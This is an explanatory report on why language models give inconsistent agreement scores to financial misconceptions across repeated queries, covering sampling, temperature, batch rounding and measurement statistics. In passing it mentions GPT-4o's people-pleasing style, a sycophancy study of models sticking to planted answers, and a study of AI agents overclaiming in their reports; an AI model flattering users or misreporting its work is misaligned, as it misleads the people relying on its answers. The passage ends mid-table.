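# Inconsistency of language model agreement across repeated queries on factual and financial statements

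## Agreement scores and the GPT-4o test on ten pairs of finance statements

"All S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable" is a common misconception. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, and an S&P 500 index fund holds shares in those companies so that its value follows the index. These funds own nearly the same shares but charge different fees, which affect how much an investor ends up with over decades.

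Researchers can give this sentence to a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and ask how much it agrees or disagrees on a scale from -100 (strongly disagree) to +100 (strongly agree). The number in the reply is an agreement score. A model that agrees with the experts would give the sentence about index funds a clearly negative score. It would give a clearly positive score to a correct statement, such as "S&P 500 funds differ in what they cost." A misconception and a correct statement on the same matter form a statement pair.

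A model's scores may vary from run to run when it is asked the same question in separate calls. A change from -80 to -70 can be harmless, but a score can also move from disagreement to agreement. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, reported such reversals when they asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about ten common financial misconceptions. If a model's position on a misconception changes between calls, two people who ask the same question may get opposite answers. Many people could be affected, since Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, cites TD Bank figures in which the share of Americans who use AI to help manage their finances rose from 10% to 55% within a year.

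### How a model produces a score

The researcher first sends the model a text called a prompt, which contains the statement, the question and a description of the scale. The model processes this text as tokens, which OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* defines as units that can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In an example from OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, one of the company's models splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!".

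The model uses the prompt's tokens to compute a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The researcher or a short program then reads the score from the reply.

Even a short reply can take several draws, one for each token. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a different rating task, in which ChatGPT graded journal articles from one to four stars. One reply printed in the paper consisted of five tokens: the word "Score", a colon, a space, the digit 3, and a star followed by line breaks. Only the fourth token carried the grade. OpenAI's interface can return the most probable alternatives at each position, so researchers can inspect the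 probabilities of the other grades at that token.

Costa, Alves and Vicente wrote the step from logits to scores out in full for agreement ratings from 0 to 5. In Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, the models answer a psychological questionnaire about morality and must begin each reply with the rating. If z(n) is the logit of the digit n, the probability that the model gives the rating n is

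p(n) = exp(z(n) / T) / [exp(z(0) / T) + exp(z(1) / T) + ... + exp(z(5) / T)]

T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next token is. Dividing the logits by a small T widens the gaps between them, so the model almost always picks the most probable token. A large T narrows the gaps, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lets developers set the temperature between 0 and 2, although some newer models do not support every setting.

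To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a model can give a misconception only three scores, -70, -20 and +40. Each score is a single token, and their logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, respectively.

| Temperature | Chance of -70 | Chance of -20 | Chance of +40 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% | -66 |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | -48 |
| 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | -34 |
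| 2 | 41.9% | 32.6% | 25.4% | -26 |

The logits are the same in every row. At a temperature of 0.2, the model almost never agrees with the misconception, while at 1 it agrees in nearly one call out of five. The average score also changes, because a higher temperature brings the three probabilities closer together. An average score therefore describes a model at a particular temperature.

On the scale from -100 to +100, a score can take more than one token, such as a minus sign followed by digits. The probability of the answer "-60" is then the probability of the minus sign multiplied by the probability of "60" after a minus sign. If the reply contains only the number, the first token, a minus sign or a digit, determines whether the model disagrees or agrees, and the rest determines only how strongly. A model that gives the minus sign a probability of 70% and a digit 30% will agree in roughly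 three calls out of ten (fewer if the digit is sometimes a zero), even if the individual scores look firm.

Models often write some reasoning before they state a number, and that reasoning also varies by chance. To measure how much this contributes, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. When a model reasons first, chance may therefore settle its position well before it states a number.

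A model has a distribution of scores for each statement, and each call returns one draw from it. Costa and colleagues tested this on some of the smaller models. They computed the expected spread of ratings from the token probabilities, then sent each question 50 times at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The spread in the actual replies agreed well with the computed one.

A single sampled score represents the distribution poorly. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which uses language models to grade companies' climate disclosures, calls using the one sampled token as the score naive and noisy. It instead averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which separated companies with top climate ratings from the rest more clearly. Using only the most probable score is also a problem, because very different distributions can share the same most probable value, as *TrustJudge* (2025)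 points out. For example, -20 is the most probable score both for a model that gives a misconception -20 in every call and for one that gives it -20 in 40% of calls and scattered positive numbers in the rest, although only the first model reliably disagrees with the misconception.

### A score and a belief

An agreement score records the position a model expressed in one reply, which may not reflect a settled belief. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. By this test, a model that agrees with a statement in one call and disagrees in the next has no belief about it. The paper also cautions that consistent answers to direct questions may not carry over to other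 situations.

Smolin and Wilder instead treat a belief as a hidden quantity between 0 and 1 that every reply reflects with some noise, and they test whether this quantity can predict what a model will do. For each of 500 cases in three domains (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments), they asked each model 16 different questions. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. In the most capable models, a single hidden number predicted the other answers well, and one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of an estimate that used all the other answers. In weak models, a stated probability predicted the other answers much less well. They did not test GPT-4o, and they asked for probabilities of events, whereas the finance test measures agreement with general statements. Still, their result is a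 reason to treat the numbers that strong models state as noisy measurements of something fairly stable.

Checking a model's agreement scores does not test its advice, because a model can give correct and consistent numbers and still change its recommendations for irrelevant reasons. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports an investment experiment with eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Cues unrelated to the payoffs changed the models' recommendations, while their probability estimates stayed close to the values given by probability theory.

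### The measurement by Ross, So and Lo

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (April 2026) mostly reports experiments in which people talked to a GPT-4o chatbot about a financial misconception they held. People who merely discussed the misconception with the chatbot often came away believing it more strongly. To explain this result, Ross and colleagues looked at GPT-4o's own agreement scores. They reasoned that if the model reliably recognised these statements as false, even an undirected conversation should have pushed people towards the truth.

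They assembled 10 statement pairs, which makes 20 statements, and queried GPT-4o five times on each, 100 ratings in all. The scale ran from -100 to +100, the same one on which the human participants had rated their own agreement. The appendix lists ten misconceptions, with the longer ones cut off after the first words. They concern:

- stocks that Wall Street analysts rate as "buy", and whether these will outperform;
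- concentrating one's money in a few stocks;
- real estate as an investment that is always safe;
- better-run companies as stocks that are always better to buy;
- S&P 500 index funds as interchangeable products;
- actively managed funds, where a manager picks the investments, and their supposedly higher returns;
- trades without a commission as trades without any cost;
- which fund to pick from several similar ones;
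- stocks that pay dividends as the better investment;
- picking the peaks and troughs of the market.

Ross and colleagues drew the ten misconceptions from the research literature and sorted them into three kinds: illusions about predicting performance, errors about risk and diversification, and misunderstandings of how financial products work and what they cost. They do not explicitly say that the ten pairs in the GPT-4o test use these misconceptions, but it is a reasonable inference because the number and subject match and the paper describes no other set.

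The main finding is that GPT-4o gave several of the misconceptions positive scores on average, meaning it leaned towards agreeing with statements that the finance literature rejects. Ross and colleagues also call the model's position noisy. For several misconceptions, it agreed on some calls and disagreed on others. They had expected a consistent model to mirror its scores within each pair, agreeing strongly with one statement and disagreeing equally strongly with the other, but they did not see this.

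A model can have a positive average score on a misconception without a wide spread, or a wide spread without a positive average. Suppose a misconception gets the scores +30, +40, +30, +35 and +40. The average is +35 and the scores barely vary, so every user will hear roughly the same wrong answer. Now suppose the scores are -60, -50, +20, -40 and -70. The average is -40, which is on the correct side, but one user in five would see the model mildly agree with the misconception. (Both sets of scores are invented.) Averaging over many calls would help a developer only in the second case. The paper's text groups both faults under inconsistency and does not name the misconceptions that showed each one.

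How serious an error a positive score is also depends on the statement's wording. Two of the misconceptions contain the word "always", so a single counterexample makes them false. Others, like the one about dividend stocks, describe a tendency or give advice, and can be read as true for some investors. A score of +20 for "real estate is always a safe investment" would be a plain error, but the same score for the dividend statement might reflect a charitable reading. If the model interpreted that statement charitably in one call and strictly in the next, its scores would swing in the way Ross and colleagues describe. Without scores for each statement, there is no way to tell how much of the noise comes from loose wording.

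### What the paper leaves out

Ross and colleagues present the scores in a chart, without a table of values, and do not print the prompt that asked for the ratings. The prompt matters because their chatbot was instructed to act as a financial expert and was given reasoning from finance professors. The positive scores for misconceptions would be very surprising if the rating prompt included the same material, but easier to understand if GPT-4o received only a statement and a scale. A prompt can also ask for the number alone or allow some reasoning first, in which case random variation in the reasoning can also affect the score.

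The paper also doesn't report the temperature. Five calls at a temperature of 0.2 with scores on both sides of zero would suggest that the model has almost no preference between agreeing and disagreeing. At a temperature of 1, the same scores could come from a model with a definite lean towards disagreement, like the one in the third row of the table above. The methods section describes the chatbot only as "a version of GPT-4o", and OpenAI has offered at least three dated versions, from May, August and November 2024.

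Ross and colleagues cite the chart's error bars, which mark the spread around each average, as evidence that the model's position can swing. They do not explain what the bars represent, and the possible meanings lead to different conclusions. For example, five invented scores for one statement, four of +5 and one of +60, all express agreement. Their average is +16 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 25, so a bar of one standard deviation reaches below zero although the model never disagreed. The standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. Here it is about 11, so a bar of one standard error stays above zero. Only a bar from the lowest score to the highest would cross zero exactly when the model had both agreed and disagreed. The evidence for real reversals is therefore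 the researchers' sentence about replies that spanned agreement and disagreement. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since they had the individual scores, but a reader cannot count the reversals.

The averages are also uncertain because each statement has only five scores. If the scores for a misconception have a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of their average is about 18, and an average of +15 could easily come from a model whose long-run average is slightly negative. A small positive average for one misconception is therefore weak evidence that the model tends to agree with it, though luck is less likely to explain all the positive averages, since there were several.

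### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and in some ways an unusual one. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as complacent and people-pleasing, and reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still picked it on a given day when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody has published a repeat of the test of Ross and colleagues on a newer model. An exact repeat will soon be difficult because OpenAI will shut down the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o in its standard developer interface on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May version.

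The nearest evidence on newer models comes from other tasks, where some models were almost perfectly consistent at a low temperature and another was not. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how a described person would answer two survey questions, with ten runs per person at a temperature of 0.2. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

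Some newer models also do not allow a low temperature. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature of zero, gave 65% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1 in that setup, did so for only 13%. The paper links the difference to temperature, but the two models differ in many other ways. Repeating the finance test on a model that requires a higher temperature may therefore involve more randomness than the original test of GPT-4o did.

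Repeatability does not show which side a model takes, and the closest comparison on that question comes from psychology. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that GPT-4o endorsed 24% of a set of popular myths under a neutral prompt, against 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's agreement with misconceptions is evidently not confined to finance, and at least one other model did much better on the same material. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it studied the spending and investment advice they give in reply to ordinary people's questions, not their agreement with statements. Whether a current model would still give a positive score to any of the ten misconceptions is unknown but easy to test, since the original test took 100 short calls.

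## Why the same statement gets different scores

Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each finance statement five times, and the scores for several misconceptions were positive in some runs and negative in others. Random sampling can affect both the score and any words the model writes before it. Scores can also change when random sampling is turned off, because servers do not always add numbers in the same order and a provider can replace the model behind a name between two calls.

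### Chance in the choice of the number

The formula given earlier for ratings from 0 to 5 works for any other set of tokens. Researchers call it the softmax. With z for a token's logit and T for the temperature, dividing the probabilities of two tokens, a and b, gives

p(a) / p(b) = exp((z(a) - z(b)) / T)

How often the model picks a rather than b therefore depends only on the gap between their logits and on the temperature.

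Suppose a model sampled at temperature 1 scores a misconception +60 with probability 0.55 and -40 with probability 0.45, and that each score is a single token. The average score is 0.55 × 60 - 0.45 × 40 = 15, with a standard deviation of about 50, but every call returns either +60 or -40. Two calls have opposite signs 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45), and five calls include both agreement and disagreement 93% of the time.

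The logit gap behind these probabilities is small, about 0.20. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 multiplies its effect by five, but the model still returns -40 in 27% of calls. If the initial probability of +60 had been 0.95, the same change would have removed practically all of the variation. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token instead. The model in the example would then return +60 in every call, consistently agreeing with the misconception.

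### Words before the number

When a model gives its reasons before its score, its opening words can affect the score. A model asked about dividend stocks might start with the regular income they provide, which makes a positive score more likely, or with the fact that a payout reduces what the company is worth, which makes a negative score more likely.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) calls this process "hypothesis lock-in". In its mathematical model, a language model first draws a hypothesis at random, given the question. It then draws each token of its reasoning given the question, the hypothesis and the reasoning so far, and then states an answer. Tokens that contradict the hypothesis have a low probability, so the reasoning mostly supports it. The paper describes this as an idealisation, since a real model does not draw a hypothesis in a separate step.

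Experimental evidence suggests that single words can have this effect. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, a predecessor of GPT-4o, answer questions from seven sets of tasks. At each position in an answer, they swapped in other probable tokens and had the model finish the text repeatedly from there. Many answers contained a "forking token", where the likely outcome changed abruptly. For one question, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when the model switched almost entirely to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks.

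When a model writes out its reasoning first, little is left to chance by the time it reaches its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had a model write its reasoning and then choose one of four verdicts. In 279 replies, the median probability of the verdict it wrote was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. This limits what researchers can learn from token probabilities. If an opening word determines whether the score is +60 or -40, the score can have a probability near 1 in every reply and still split 55 to 45 across calls, which only repeated calls would reveal.

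Newer models also stick to a position already in the text. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested this by planting an answer in the conversation as if the model had already given it. When the planted answer was one the model gives in only a minority of fresh attempts, its next answer differed from the planted one about half as often (0.53 times) as a fresh answer would have. Adding a written rationale reduced this ratio to about 0.4. The experiment tested a second answer in a conversation, so it only indirectly supports the claim about a single reply.

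A model's answer can still change during longer reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning and used two differently worded requests for an answer at the same point. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. A model that reasons at length may therefore settle on an answer late, and its opening words may matter less.

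A model's answer may also change without a matching change in its reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two experimental conditions. In most models, the reasoning was about as similar across conditions as when the answer stayed the same. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed with its answer. This fits the idea that GPT-4o's scores depend on its arguments, but the two conditions used different prompts, and Ross and colleagues may have asked for only a number.

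### Different answers at a temperature of zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of the variation in a model's wording. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. The prompts included requests for summaries, advice and short translations.

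| Model | Distinct replies at temperature 0 | Distinct replies at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 98.7% |

These figures count every difference in wording, so two replies that give the same advice in different words count as distinct. They therefore don't measure how often a position reverses.

The variation at temperature zero comes partly from rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so they round after each addition, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes its logits with a very large number of additions, so a different order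 can change their last digits.

The order of addition changes because a server usually handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its programs split up sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame the parallel processors in graphics chips, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the same large multiplication was run 1,000 times on one chip, it gave exactly the same result every time. A model's calculation is normally repeatable too if the batch is the same.

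To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the arithmetic programs with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because removing the supposed cause removed all the variation. The new versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies in a separate test with a smaller model.

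Batch size cannot explain all the differences, however. Nicholson ran Llama locally, one request at a time, and a model that always gave the same reply would have scored 5% or less on her measure. The paper does not identify what caused the remaining differences.

A rounding difference has few chances to change a bare agreement score, because the score is only a few tokens long. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's most probable next token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. None changed when they repeated the run without a batch. But the chance of at least one change grows with the length of the reply. After training a similar model on school mathematics problems, they found that 53.8% of its answers, which averaged about 119 tokens, differed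 somewhere between the two batch sizes. If a model reasons before it gives a score, a rounding difference can change an early word and therefore the argument that follows.

The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. In a comparison over the same number of steps, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted no changed tokens with 32-bit numbers, 45 with the 16-bit format float16 and 320 with bfloat16, another 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits and is common in deployed models. The effect of batching also varied with the length of the text. For one model, batching had no effect at 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, but it did at 384 tokens in batches of 8 and 16. A researcher who tests only one length could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is perfectly repeatable.

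### Model updates between calls

A provider can also change which model answers a request, since developers often use a general name that the provider may later connect to a newer version. Some services also forward requests for one model to several companies, which may run it on different hardware or software. Either change can shift the whole distribution of scores, so scores collected on the same day might agree with each other but differ from those collected a week later.

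Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used AI models to grade texts. They ran some of their tests eight days apart under the same undated model names, and say that an update or a change in how requests were forwarded could have contributed to the differences. The service they used for one model, DeepSeek, had spread its requests over 11 providers. For another model, Jev, they ran a separate stability test and recorded that the same version answered all 2,250 requests, so an update could not explain the variation in that test.

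Ross and colleagues give neither the version of GPT-4o used in the finance test nor the dates of the calls, so it is impossible to tell whether an update affected the scores. An effect is unlikely if they made all the calls within a few minutes.

### Why near-ties matter most

All of these causes have more effect when a model is almost equally likely to agree or disagree. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this for rounding differences in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each prompt 50 times while varying the other prompts in the batch, using models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on four kinds of chip. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed clearly. The logits varied by similar amounts in both cases, so the difference came from the softmax.

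In the simplest case, the model chooses between two tokens and picks "agree" with probability p at a temperature of 1. A small change d in the logit gap then changes p by about p(1 - p)d. The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Two independent calls give different answers with probability 2p(1 - p), twice that factor. The table below shows both effects for a change of 0.1 in the gap, close to the typical disturbance of 0.08 that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured with bfloat16.

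| Probability of agreeing | Probability after the gap grows by 0.1 | Chance that two calls disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.816 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 2% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding differences can substantially affect text generated at temperatures above zero. The effect on a single agreement score is probably minor. When the probability of agreement is 0.5, rounding shifts it by two or three percentage points, while ordinary sampling already makes half of all pairs of calls give different answers. However, Fu and colleagues ran their experiments on one chip at a time, and the effect could be larger in large commercial models, which run across many chips.

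At a temperature of zero, the chosen token changes only if rounding error reverses the order of the top two tokens, so their logits must be much closer. All 62 changes in the float16 test occurred at steps where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3% of steps had a gap that small. With bfloat16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw changes at gaps of up to 0.5 in the model trained on mathematics problems. A model with the 0.20 gap from the earlier example could therefore sometimes answer -40 at a temperature of zero, depending on its number format.

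The clearest evidence about whole verdicts comes from a grading study by Rao and Callison-Burch, who used Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They had it judge five times whether students' chemistry answers met certain criteria, with 819 judgments in each pass. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, depending on how they asked the question. Every change occurred where the verdict was already close, with an average probability of "met" within 0.1 of 0.5. Small shifts in the probabilities were far more common. Even with the steadiest version of the question, only 36% of the probabilities were identical in all five passes.

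*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found much the same for five such classifiers, each given the same 50 items twice. Four returned the same decision both times for every item, and the fifth did so for 96% of them. The probabilities varied slightly. A chatbot that draws its tokens at random should vary more. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that required a temperature of 1, repeated its verdict on only 71 of 82 items.

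Studies of chatbots as judges also find that the changes cluster on a few items:

- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 questions ten times at a temperature of zero. It was unanimous on 40 questions. On the other ten, two runs contradicted each other about a third of the time.
- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models changed their preference about 14% of the time on average. Many of the 29 questions produced no changes at all, while a few came close to a coin flip.
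- Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents eight times each in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), and was unanimous on 91.1%. Where it was not, it mostly wavered between calling a report an explicit overclaim and calling it merely misleading.

This clustering would be expected if near-ties cause the changes, but it does not prove that they do. *Pinned and Still Unstable*, for example, calls the ten changing questions "close calls" because their verdicts changed, without independently measuring how close they were. The Jev result is more convincing because the probabilities show which items were close. Nobody has published such probabilities for agreement scores on finance statements.

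### What could make a finance statement a near-tie

Loose wording may be one cause, because it lets a model read a statement charitably in one call and strictly in the next. Even the word "always" may not prevent this, since a model may read "Better-run companies are always better stocks to buy" as a general endorsement of good management. Whether "Actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns" is true depends on what the funds are compared with and whether the returns are before or after fees.

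A statement can also leave out context that the answer depends on. "It is better to invest in stocks that pay dividends" does not mention the investor's taxes, need for income or other holdings. The model may agree if it assumes the investor is a retiree living off the payments, and may not if it assumes a young saver. Its scores could therefore differ even if it interprets every word the same way each time.

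The third possibility is that the misconception is common in the model's training text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, so it learns to give substantial probability to claims that people often make, including false ones. If articles and forum posts repeat a misconception about as often as they correct it, both answers may remain probable. Later training can strengthen the correct answer, but perhaps not equally for every topic. GPT-4o's agreement with popular psychological myths fits this explanation, although that study did not count how often the myths appear in training text.

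None of the three has been tested as a cause of unstable agreement scores on finance statements. The closest result on wording comes from Nicholson, who found that, at a temperature of zero, replacing some words of a prompt with synonyms raised GPT-4o-mini's share of distinct replies from 24% to 57%. But Nicholson counted changes in the text, so the experiment does not show that the model changed its position.

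Fairly simple tests could separate the explanations. Researchers could replace "always" with "in every case without exception", or add "after fees, over the past 20 years" to the statement about managed funds, and see whether the scores became steadier. To test the effect of popularity, they could compare common misconceptions with equally precise false statements that hardly anyone repeats. If the rare statements also received scores on both sides of zero, frequency in training text could not be the main cause.

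## How to measure the instability, and how many queries it takes

To test whether more precise wording makes a model's scores steadier, a researcher needs a measure of steadiness. There are at least five, and a model can look reliable by one and erratic by another.

### What each measure shows and misses

Suppose a model gives one statement the scores +20, +35, +60, +75 and +90 in five runs, and another statement -35, -20, +5, +20 and +35. (All scores in this section are invented unless they come from a named study.)

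To get the standard deviation, the researcher squares each score's distance from the average, adds up the squares, divides by the number of scores minus one and takes the square root. The result is 28.6 for both statements, because the second set of scores is the first moved down by 55 points. But the model agreed with the first statement every time and reversed its position on the second. The standard deviation doesn't show this difference because it measures how widely the scores scatter, regardless of where zero lies.

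The standard error of the average is 12.8 for both. With 100 runs and the same standard deviation, it would be 2.9, even though the model's answers would vary just as much. Error bars that show the standard error can therefore make an inconsistent model look consistent.

The reversal rate is the share of pairs of runs in which one score is positive and the other negative. If k of n runs agree with the statement and the rest disagree, it is

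reversal rate = 2k(n - k) / [n(n - 1)]

This gives 0% for the first statement and 60% for the second. In the long run the rate cannot exceed 50%, the value for a model that agrees half the time, so the 60% is due to the small sample. The reversal rate ignores the size of a change, so going from +2 to -2 counts as much as going from +80 to -80. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that agrees with a misconception in every run has a perfect rate of zero.

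The share of unanimous statements, those on which every run falls on the same side, is easy to understand, but it tends to decrease as runs are added because each one is another chance for a contrary answer. In the grading studies described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 was unanimous on 91% of items over eight runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80% over ten. These figures are not comparable because the studies differed in the number of runs as well as the tasks.

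For the test-retest correlation, the researcher puts all the statements to the model twice and correlates the first set of scores with the second. If V(statement) is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the statements' long-run averages and V(run) the variance between runs of the same statement, the expected correlation is

r = V(statement) / [V(statement) + V(run)]

The correlation between rounds depends on which statements are in the test. Suppose a model's scores for the same statement vary between runs with a standard deviation of 40. If the test mixes misconceptions with correct statements, their long-run averages might have a standard deviation of 60, which gives a correlation of 0.69. If it contains only misconceptions, the averages might have a standard deviation of 20, which gives a correlation of 0.20, even though the model is equally noisy. The correlation is also 1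 if every score rises by exactly 30 points in the second round, and it can remain high when the scores are consistently biased (Lin, 2027, *From Prompts to Constructs*).

Low reliability limits later analyses of the scores because, according to Lin, a measure's observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Suppose researchers tested whether people became more convinced of misconceptions that GPT-4o scored higher. With the second set of numbers above, an average of five runs has a reliability of 400 / (400 + 1,600/5), or 0.56. The observed correlation could then be at most about 0.75, even if the true relationship were perfect.

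### What five queries can show

In the earlier example, five scores with a standard deviation of 40 gave an average with a standard error of about 18 points. With only five scores to estimate the standard deviation from, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, instead of the usual 1.96, which assumes the standard deviation is known. That is about 50 points either way, so the interval around the example's average of +15 runs from -35 to +65.

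Unanimity is also weak evidence of stability. If a model gives the contrary verdict with probability q, the chance that n runs all agree is (1 - q)^n + q^n. The table shows both calculations.

| Queries | 95% interval around the average (standard deviation 40) | Chance of unanimity if 20% of verdicts are contrary | Chance of unanimity if 5% are contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±50 | 33% | 77% |
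| 10 | ±29 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | ±19 | 1% | 36% |
| 50 | ±11 | under 0.01% | 8% |
| 100 | ±8 | under 0.01% | 0.6% |

A model that gives the same answer five times in a row could still give the contrary answer up to about 45% of the time, using the usual 5% cut-off. It takes 59 unanimous answers to rule out a contrary rate above 5%.

The intervals in the table also assume that the scores form a single, roughly bell-shaped cluster. A model that answers +60 80% of the time and -40 20% of the time does not fit this assumption. In about a third of five-call samples, every call will return +60, so the standard deviation and the width of the interval will both be zero even though the model regularly reverses its answer.

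Five queries per prompt were enough for Ross and colleagues to show that reversals occur, because one positive and one negative reply to the same prompt prove it. Five were too few to show that any misconception was free of reversals. If each GPT-4o reply had a 20% chance of giving the contrary verdict, about three of the ten misconceptions would still have looked unanimous, so a count of the visible reversals probably understates the problem. Five queries also don't give a reliable score for each statement. Estimating one common standard deviation from all 100 scores would narrow the interval from about 50 points to 36, but only if every statement were equally noisy. In the grading studies, the changes clustered on a few items, which suggests that some statements are noisier than others.

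The same data would support a more precise claim about the ten misconceptions together. Their overall average rests on 50 scores, so its standard error from run-to-run variation is only 40/√50, or about 6 points. That figure applies only to these ten misconceptions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in repeated answers to a question from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. The two variances add, and repeated queries reduce only the first.

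A researcher interested in financial misconceptions in general should therefore test more misconceptions before adding runs. If the misconceptions' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 20, 50 calls give a standard error of 8.5 when split across ten misconceptions with five runs each, and 6.3 when split across 50 misconceptions with one run each. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar advantage on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls on more questions and, once those ran out, more wordings.

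### Statements, wordings and runs

Run-to-run variation is only one reason why two agreement scores differ. If the researcher also varies how the prompt is worded, the total variance splits into three parts:

V(total) = V(statement) + V(wording) + V(run)

V(statement) reflects real differences in how much the model agrees with different statements. V(wording) is the variance across the long-run averages for different wordings of the same question, and V(run) is the variance across repeated calls with the same wording.

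Two tests with the same average score can differ greatly in how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistency on each question. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about logical validity, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each one.

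The split also determines how many calls a researcher needs. For one statement, with W wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the average is

SE = √[V(wording)/W + V(run)/(W × R)]

More runs reduce only the second term. If a particular wording makes the model 25 points more favourable, it does so in every run, so the average of a thousand runs will still be 25 points too high. Repeating one wording therefore does not show how the model responds to other wordings. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 25 between wordings and 40 between runs.

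| Wordings | Runs of each | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 31 |
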